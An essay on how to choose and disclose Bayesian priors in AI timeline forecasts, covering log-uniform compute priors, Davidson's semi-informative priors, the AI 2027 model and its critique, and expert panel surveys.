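Even a genuine law of this kind would count against a level prior. Suppose each tenfold rise in compute makes the feasible tasks 20 times as long, and the capability requires tasks 8,000 times as long as today's. The threshold is then three powers of ten above today's compute, and the forecaster's credence should peak there. To keep her prior level, she must be unsure how long the tasks need to be and give equal credence to equal ratios of task length. She is then judging that nothing favours one step in task length over another, instead of one step in compute, and a critic can question that judgement again.

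The defender could also point out that estimates of the threshold differ by many powers of ten. Besides the evolutionary figure, Davidson considered the computation one human brain does over 30 years of learning. At 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds, this is 10^24 FLOP, 17 powers of ten below the evolutionary figure. A prior that is flat in compute up to 10^41 would give practically no probability to anything near 10^24, so someone who takes both numbers seriously cannot hold it.

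This is a good reason to prefer log FLOP to plain FLOP, but it doesn't support a uniform prior either. People usually reach such estimates by multiplying several rough figures. The errors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum of many independent log errors tends towards a bell curve. Both kinds of evidence therefore support using a log scale better than they support spreading probability evenly along it.

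### What a FLOP buys

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, so the threshold falls over time, though we have so far treated it as a fixed number of operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the historical gain at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If we read that as a saving in compute, a capability that needs 10^32 FLOP with today's algorithms would need about 6 × 10^30 after four years at the lower rate and 8 × 10^28 at the higher one. The forecaster therefore has to say which year's algorithms she has in mind.

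If progress divides every threshold by the same factor, her log-uniform prior shifts down the scale but keeps its shape. The first two claims still hold, and only the end points change. But progress might save more compute at some levels of capability than at others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests this by sorting models into bands of similar capability and, within each band, picking out those that used less training compute than any earlier model. Where a band has at least three such models, it fits a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling. A few models per band are not enough to show whether the rates differ, but the method measures the right quantity. If the requirement falls faster in some bands than in others, a prior that is log-uniform for this year's algorithms will not be log-uniform for those of 2030.

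A data shortage could also make equal steps in log compute unequal in effect. Developers can spend extra compute on a larger model or more training data, and Tadepalli lists correcting the balance between them among the easy gains researchers have already used up. If good data runs short, developers can no longer increase both together, and the step from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP may achieve less than the step from 10^26 to 10^27 did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030, but experts disagree about whether shortages of data and energy will then force fundamental changes. A forecaster who expects a shortage should move credence to higher thresholds, or to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough alone.

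A total in FLOP combines training on text with later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. We have no reason to assume that an operation achieves the same in both. The training compute a system needs also depends on how long its users let it run, because a system that fails when it has a minute to work on a problem may succeed when it has an hour.

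These gains can outweigh the growth of compute itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, but that the best models were improving as if it were growing more than 30-fold. The difference came from better algorithms and from improvements made after the initial training, many of which use more run-time computation. Developers need about nine years to cover six powers of ten at 4.5-fold growth, and about four years at 30-fold growth.

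Forecasters can restore a fixed threshold by counting effective compute, the physical compute that would have been needed to reach the same performance without the efficiency improvements. To compare that threshold with a planned training run, a forecaster has to convert it back to physical compute. Tadepalli finds that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. A log-uniform prior over effective compute may well be easier to defend than one over physical compute, but the forecaster then also needs a prior over the rate of efficiency progress.

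### Davidson's three kinds of trial

Davidson's main method did without an upper end point. He treated AI research since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field, as a series of trials that had all failed to produce AGI. He considered three kinds of trial:

- a calendar year
- a 1% rise in the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI
- a 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run so far

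Whichever kind he used, he assumed that every trial had the same unknown chance of success.

De Finetti would have called this a judgement of exchangeability, which doesn't require assuming an unknown chance. Someone who counts calendar years thinks their order doesn't matter, so 1957 was as good an opportunity as 2019. Someone who counts percentage increases in compute thinks that raising spending on it from $1 to $1.01 in 1956 was as good an opportunity as a 1% increase on GPT-3, the largest system of 2020. Few people would accept either judgement literally, and Davidson called the constant chance unrealistic.

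The choice between them still makes a large difference. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The estimate doubled between the first two because he assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. A person who thinks AGI depends on effort will count those extra trials, but one who thinks it depends on ideas maturing over time may not.

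Davidson did argue for counting compute in percentages. He borrowed a model from the economics of research in which the level of AI technology, A, rises with the largest amount of compute used so far, C:

dA/dt = δ × (dC/dt) × A^φ.

If φ is below 1, A ends up proportional to C^(1/(1 − φ)), so each 1% rise in compute raises the level of technology by about 1/(1 − φ)%. He then assumed that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

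The evidence for the first step comes from the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. This evidence is about people, and Davidson applied it to compute only as a toy model. He admitted that the second step was not trivial, since one could instead give equal chances to equal absolute rises in technology. If φ is 0, technology is proportional to compute, so this alternative gives equal chances to equal absolute rises in FLOP. He preferred equal percentage rises because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. His argument for the log scale therefore rests on an opinion about technology that another person could reject.

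### How he chose the numbers

To represent his uncertainty about the chance of success, Davidson used beta distributions, a family that includes the priors of both our doctors. He described each one by two numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the credence that the very first trial will succeed. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how slowly failures change that credence. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

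1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule, which the first doctor followed, has N = 2 and v = 1. The second doctor's prior has v = 1/2 instead.

Laplace's rule gave a 20% probability of AGI by 2036, but Davidson rejected it because it would have required researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. He wanted a first-trial probability that reflected how rarely ambitious projects succeed right away, and he adjusted it to the length of the trial so that the choice between years and months would not affect the result. This solved the problem of how finely to divide time, but not the problem of whether to count time, researchers or compute.

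For calendar years, he looked at technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and inventions that had transformed work and society. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, adds that he looked at how long mathematicians took to resolve notable conjectures. He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With one virtual success, 64 failures by 2020 and 16 trials to come, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

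A subjectivist could accept nearly all of this. Davidson said that his probabilities were reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and that other people using his method would get different results. He tested priors by their predictions and compared AGI with other cases. He ended up suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. His weakest input was also the one that mattered most. A reader who thinks AGI is harder than the comparison technologies can choose 1/1000 for it and get 1.5% instead of 4.2%.

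### His figures and the years since

Davidson's headline estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His final table gives the central figure as 7.5%, after combining the three kinds of trial and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Epoch AI's summary mistakenly gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4%. The first-trial probability was 1/300, and 4% is the resulting probability of AGI by 2036.

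He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. We can't simply adopt that number now, because compute has grown much faster than his cautious scenario allowed. He started from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and considered increases of 3.3 and 6.3 powers of ten by 2036. If the estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026 is right, compute grew by three powers of ten in six years. On the trend of 3.5-fold growth a year, it would pass his higher figure around 2032.

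Two of his priors are simple enough to update by hand. Both start at 10^21 FLOP and use the evolutionary figure of 10^41 FLOP. One is the log-uniform prior, and the other is a beta prior that gives AGI a 50% probability by 10^41 FLOP and has no upper limit. The last column assumes that no system so far meets his definition of AGI and that the largest run reaches 10^31.4 FLOP in 2035.

| Prior | Davidson's estimate for 2036, lower and higher spending | Updated estimate for 2035 |
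|---|---|---|
| Beta, 50% by 10^41 FLOP | 13% and 22% | 16% |
| Log-uniform, with 20% above 10^41 FLOP | 15% and 28% | 25% |

Three more tenfold increases in compute without AGI lower the beta prior's probability for the next tenfold range from about 4.2% to 3.8%, but raise the log-uniform prior's from 4.5% to 5.1%. Under the beta prior, each failure is evidence that AGI is harder than expected. The log-uniform prior instead spreads its probability over a fixed range of compute, so ruling out part of that range makes AGI more likely in each part that remains. Anyone who chooses a log-uniform prior is committed to this consequence, and I suspect many people who find it natural to give every tenfold range the same probability would not accept it if someone described it to them first.

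### Weights on biological anchors

Davidson took the 10^41 figure from a 2020 draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI by comparing the training of AI systems with computation in nature. According to Epoch AI, she roughly assumed that training compute was the biggest bottleneck and asked how much a transformative system would need. Her biological anchors differed by many powers of ten, and no experiment could show which was right, so she weighted them by her own judgement.

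Davidson did something similar on a smaller scale. He used four methods to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036 from compute, and they gave 11%, 12%, 18% and 22%. He said he was happy to weigh them equally, and reported about 15%. Someone who put all the weight on one method could report as little as 11% or as much as 22%.

Each anchor is a reason to put credence at a particular place on the scale, so a mixture of anchors has peaks where a log-uniform prior is flat. The anchors' figures are as far apart as 10^24 and 10^41, which also makes a log scale a natural choice. A critic can dispute an anchor by asking whether evolution's computation is relevant to what engineers need. The weights are harder to dispute, because they express how plausible the author finds each comparison.

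### Models of 2026

More recent models usually forecast how much work AI can do at each level of compute, rather than a single threshold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development. The simplified model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

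In the simple model, the automated share of the work follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of effective compute. We can think of each task as having its own compute threshold, and of the automated share as the proportion of thresholds that developers have passed. If the thresholds were spread log-uniformly, the share would rise in a straight line between two end points. The logistic curve uses the same logarithmic scale but puts most thresholds near the middle and a few far out on either side, with no sharp cutoff at either end.

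The model's author illustrated the slope in an online discussion, using an example in which AI had made software engineers 1.6 times as productive by the start of 2026. Under the model's simplifying assumptions, AI had then automated 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%, of the work. If the share was 20% a year earlier, and effective compute grew 45-fold in between, the ratio of automated to remaining work rose from 1:4 to 3:5, a factor of 2.4. On a logistic curve, every further 45-fold increase in effective compute multiplies this ratio by 2.4. Reaching 95% automation would then take another 6.5 powers of ten of effective compute.

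The result is very sensitive to the starting figures. The 1.6 was the AI Futures team's median guess, and a member of the team replied that it should have been 1.8. With 1.8, 95% automation takes 4.5 powers of ten, a hundred times less compute than with 1.6.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve, which two points aren't enough to determine. A straight line through 20% and 37.5% reaches 99% after another 5.8 powers of ten of effective compute, while the logistic curve takes 9.6. If effective compute kept growing 45-fold a year, the line would reach 99% in mid-2029 and the logistic curve in late 2031.

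Both sides of the discussion treated the logistic curve as an assumption. The member of the AI Futures team doubted that there was enough evidence to say what trend productivity follows, and found the simple model implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040. Its author agreed that his overall views were less certain than the model. He thought the main remaining question was whether the curve would continue to hold, with later tasks as easy to automate as the early ones. He also wanted to test the model against measurements of how much AI speeds up engineers. Nobody has yet justified the logistic assumption, but it is in a better position than a log-uniform prior over a single future threshold, which can't be tested this way.

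Tadepalli handles the scale differently. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra compute or human researchers, and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Compute here means the compute used to run the automated researchers, not to train them. Both improvements depend on a level of technology, A, which he notes has no natural units.

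If we replaced A with its square, a 1% rise in it would improve efficiency by half as much, and further progress would get harder at half the rate, so the ratio between the two would stay the same. Tadepalli bases his conditions for an explosion on ratios of this kind, so this choice of scale does not affect his answer. This holds only for changes that raise A to a power. He still assumes that each 1% rise in technology removes a constant percentage of the tasks only humans can do, and that the times humans need for tasks follow a particular long-tailed distribution. He states both assumptions and calls the first particularly important for capability.

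Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs together. The compute forecaster needs a closely related rate, for training rather than research, to estimate how far her end points will move by 2030.

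## What forecasters should disclose about their priors

Tadepalli wrote down the assumptions behind his result, so a reader who rejects one of them knows where the disagreement lies. Readers of AI forecasts often get much less, perhaps a median date and a chart. If a prior is somebody's belief, publishing it is a form of testimony, and readers need the same information they would want from any other witness before relying on her opinion.

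### Seven disclosures

A forecaster should tell her readers:

- Whose belief the prior is, and about what event. Readers can question a person about her reasons, but they can't question an average. If one forecaster gives a threshold below 10^29 FLOP a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%, their average is 25%, which neither of them believes.
- Which scale she used, and why. The choice can move a forecast from 0.1% to 50%, and the word "uniform" doesn't reveal it.
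- The end points, and what the distribution implies in ordinary words, because few people can read a probability off a density curve.
- Some predictions that she has worked out and accepts, so that a reader who finds one of them absurd has something definite to object to.
- What evidence she has already used, so that readers don't count it twice.
- What would change her mind, and how far. As Lecam pointed out, two people can report the same curve for different reasons, and they may then react differently to the same news.
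- Where informed people disagree with her. Her distribution shows how unsure she is, which may be very different from how much her colleagues' opinions vary.

Counting evidence twice can make readers too confident. Suppose a forecaster has a log-uniform prior over the threshold, and researchers extrapolate from small runs to an estimate in the middle of her range, with a typical error of a factor of three. After updating, she is about 68% sure that the threshold lies within a factor of three of the estimate. Readers who apply the same estimate again to her updated distribution will be about 68% sure that it lies within a factor of 2.2. Double counting is sometimes harmless, though. If failed training runs have already ruled out thresholds below 10^28 FLOP, ruling them out again changes nothing.

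### A statement for the log-uniform prior

The forecaster with the log-uniform prior could cover all of this in less than a page. The details here are invented.

> This is my own opinion about how much training compute a system would need to show the capability, using the algorithms of 2026. I think there is a 20% chance that 10^32 FLOP would not be enough. Otherwise, I give every tenfold range from 10^26 to 10^32 the same probability. I chose the upper end because developers may reach it by about 2035, which is not evidence about what the capability needs. I think in ratios because estimates of such thresholds differ by many powers of ten, but I have no comparable reason for making the ranges equally likely. Within my range, a bell curve centred on 10^29 would fit what I know roughly as well, and would give 2% to a threshold below 10^27, where I give 17%. I am 40% sure that the threshold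 is below 10^29, while a colleague who thinks in equal amounts of compute gives that 0.1%. My 40% falls to 36% once I account for the largest runs so far, which lack the capability at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If every run up to 10^31 fails, I will be 60% sure that 10^32 is not enough either, and I accept that implication. If small runs pointed to a particular threshold, to within a factor of three, I would give up the even spread and centre my opinion there.

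Writing this statement would probably change her forecast, for example by making her add the 20% chance that 10^32 FLOP is not enough. It would also show that she cannot justify the even spread. Some readers will trust her less for admitting this, but they can see that her figure for the range below 10^27 FLOP is much less reliable than her median.

### Publishing code and publishing beliefs

Readers may not be able to tell what a forecaster believes even if she publishes all of a model's code. The code shows that an input is 10%, but it may not show whether she measured that figure, believes it, or entered it only to get the program running.

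The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the research group whose model METR later simplified. The group also released a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, and its code. A computational physicist who writes as titotal read the code and published a long criticism that June.

One of the forecasting methods started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability. But titotal found that the simulation used a date range each forecaster had entered by judgement, not this curve. Eli Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Nikola Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted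 curve by judgement, but agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

Another input mattered more. The forecasters gave a probability of 40–45% to an accelerating trend, in which the length of task AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

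after which the task length is infinite, whatever it was at the start. When a critic reran the model with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed within a few years, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland conceded that this was probably wrong. He would have thought such strong acceleration much less likely if AI had started from so low a level. The rerun was in effect one of Good's imagined results, and it revealed a condition behind the 40–45% that nobody had written down.

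The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. Lifland also argued that accounting for every important factor requires estimating some of them by intuition, and that a published model exposes those estimates better than a vague justification would. He has a point, because titotal could find the problems only by reading the code, but readers should not have to do that to learn which numbers are opinions.

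The exchange also shows how "it is my prior" can end a discussion. titotal offered another accelerating curve that fitted the past data about as well. It predicted that AI would handle tasks a few months long by 2030, whereas the team's type of curve predicted infinitely long ones. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the alternative felt less plausible to them. A critic can't easily argue with that, and Kadane would expect readers to lose interest. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had also given a reason that evidence could support or undermine. They said that progress from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than progress from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way, because AI systems have fewer examples of them to learn from.

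Sometimes nobody claims to believe a model's inputs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI under its default settings. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, those settings extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. That warning is useful, but readers still don't have anyone's forecast. Davidson gave readers both a warning and a forecast, since he said he had set his weights by intuition and provided a tool for entering other inputs.

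### What existing standards require

Statisticians have standards for parts of this problem. O'Hagan, who called objective Bayesian methods a heresy, developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) with Jeremy Oakley to obtain priors from groups of experts. A facilitator reviews the available evidence with the experts. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, a median, and usually the quartiles, which divide the probability into four equal parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, who discuss why they differ. The experts then agree on a distribution that a rational impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The facilitator keeps a record of the process.

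Asking for medians and quartiles avoids part of the problem of scales. A median of 10^29 FLOP is the same whether the forecaster thinks in FLOP or in powers of ten, because half the probability lies on each side of it. The problem returns when the facilitator draws a curve between the quartiles, so the record should include the scale she used.

SHELF's final distribution is awkward for a subjectivist because it represents the beliefs of an imaginary observer, whom de Finetti might have recognized as his "Mr Somebody". The SHELF record helps because it includes what each expert thought before the discussion. A forecasting group that uses SHELF should publish those individual judgements with the agreed distribution.

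Kruschke (2021) wrote *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* in response to surveys which found that reports of statistical analyses often leave out important information. The guidelines reduce to six steps, which *Clear and reproducible Bayesian statistical reports* recommends as a checklist. The analyst explains the model and justifies the prior, reports the computation, describes the posterior, gives the criteria for any decisions, shows how the results change under other priors, and makes the analysis reproducible.

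These steps suit a study with data. The compute forecaster has hardly any, so her report would consist almost entirely of the first step and the comparison with other priors. An analyst could also complete all six steps without saying whether anybody believes the prior or what would change it. That omission may not matter in a clinical trial with thousands of patients, but an AI forecast can depend almost entirely on the prior.

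### Named forecasters

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland updated their forecasts for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Giving the two medians separately was a good decision, because a single team median of mid-2029 would have hidden a two-year disagreement.

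Kokotajlo also disclosed that he had changed his mind. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that the feasible task length doubled every four months, and at that rate the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

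But Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in two ways. Its measured task length was part of the new data on the trend, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because the model impressed him. This is legitimate if he found the model more useful than he had expected of a system with that task length. If he was simply impressed that it could do such long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice. He could have told readers which it was in one more sentence.

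One reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland differed. One clue in the update was that Lifland expected task lengths to double every 4.5 months. Going from 1.5 hours, roughly the level that April, to a working year takes about ten doublings, so an extra half month per doubling adds only about five months. Most of the two-year gap must have come from other inputs.

The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came much closer to full disclosure. It compared the forecasters' inputs side by side and added a simpler model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI had already doubled programmers' speed (a gain of 1) and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up (a gain of 19). He expected the gain to double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring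 of 2028.

Kokotajlo also explained where the five months came from. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, which would have given a date in late 2027, but he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly. Knowing this helps anyone combining the forecasts, because averaging Kokotajlo's with Lifland's as if they were independent gives Lifland's opinion too much weight.

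The forecasters admitted that they had never been clear about what they were forecasting. Some had assumed that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible, but their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other delays. They now forecast only the fastest technically feasible progress. A planner who expects governments to slow AI down should therefore use later dates than theirs.

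They were less specific about what would change their minds. When a reader asked how much another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, someone at the AI Futures Project replied that it should fall on average, but that they might become less confident if progress looked slower than expected, because their probability would spread over more years. Forecasters ought to work out such predictions in advance, preferably with numbers.

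### A panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have very accurate records in earlier tournaments. For its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% probability and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065.

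The 2050 median is conditional, and it is easy to quote it without the 80% probability of the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median 80% and the median 2050 may come from different people. The institute should have published the unconditional probabilities too. It also described AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while a footnote refers to outperforming the best humans.

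The wording of such questions matters because a forecast of what a panel will say differs from a forecast about AI. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the institute had confused the two in an earlier report. That report gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. Her best answer to the survey question is then

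0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The institute corrected the wording but defended the question, arguing that it can later score a forecast about votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but titotal is right that a survey should also ask experts directly what they believe.

The panel does well on predictions that events can test. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models. The median forecast left almost no room for progress in the nearly eight months that remained, which suggests that the experts' medians were too low.

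In a rare measurement of how much informed people differ, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, the whole panel's spread is about 1.4 times a typical member's. A reader who sees only one expert's distribution will therefore underestimate the uncertainty among experts, even if that expert describes her own belief perfectly.

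### Thin opinions and late reasons

Careful disclosure can make a weak opinion look stronger than it is. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) claimed to hold views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found that this was not accurate. The commenter added that these views were evidently not very stable on reflection. Many people who publish a median to the nearest half-year probably have similarly unstable views.

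A forecaster can check how stable her prior is by answering the same questions again a few weeks later, without looking at her first answers. If she says 50% at first and 35% later, and has learned nothing in between, she should publish "35–50%". De Finetti was content with ranges of this kind. If her model needs a single number, she can run it at both ends of the range and report both results.

Reasons may also come after the opinion they are supposed to support. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The team then worked on the story and the supporting research in parallel. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs that fitted his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. But the research was also a significant part of why Kokotajlo moved his median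 to 2028.

Readers can judge an argument about AI on its merits, no matter when somebody thought of it, but they can't treat a model as independent support for an opinion that helped to choose its inputs. Forecasters can reduce this problem by writing down their inputs before they see the results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes an attempt to do this, and discloses that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before he set some of his inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if a different person had supplied the inputs for each method.

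### A common baseline

Forecasters probably won't agree on one prior, though some readers would like one so that they can compare forecasts without studying everybody's opinions. Bayesians have not even agreed on how to conduct an analysis. In *Discussion points for Bayesian inference*, Aczel, Hoekstra, Gelman and nine colleagues asked why, summarized where they agreed and disagreed, and offered a guide to thinking through the choices.

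A common baseline could still be useful beside each forecaster's own prior, much as the IPCC printed Forster and Gregory's result on two bases. Suppose everyone forecasting a compute threshold also reported what their evidence implies under a log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP. If two forecasters get different answers under this shared prior, they are using different evidence or interpreting it differently. If only their own forecasts differ, the difference comes from their priors. The comparison doesn't work without evidence, because everyone would report the same 50% for a threshold below 10^29 FLOP, and readers might mistake the baseline for a consensus.
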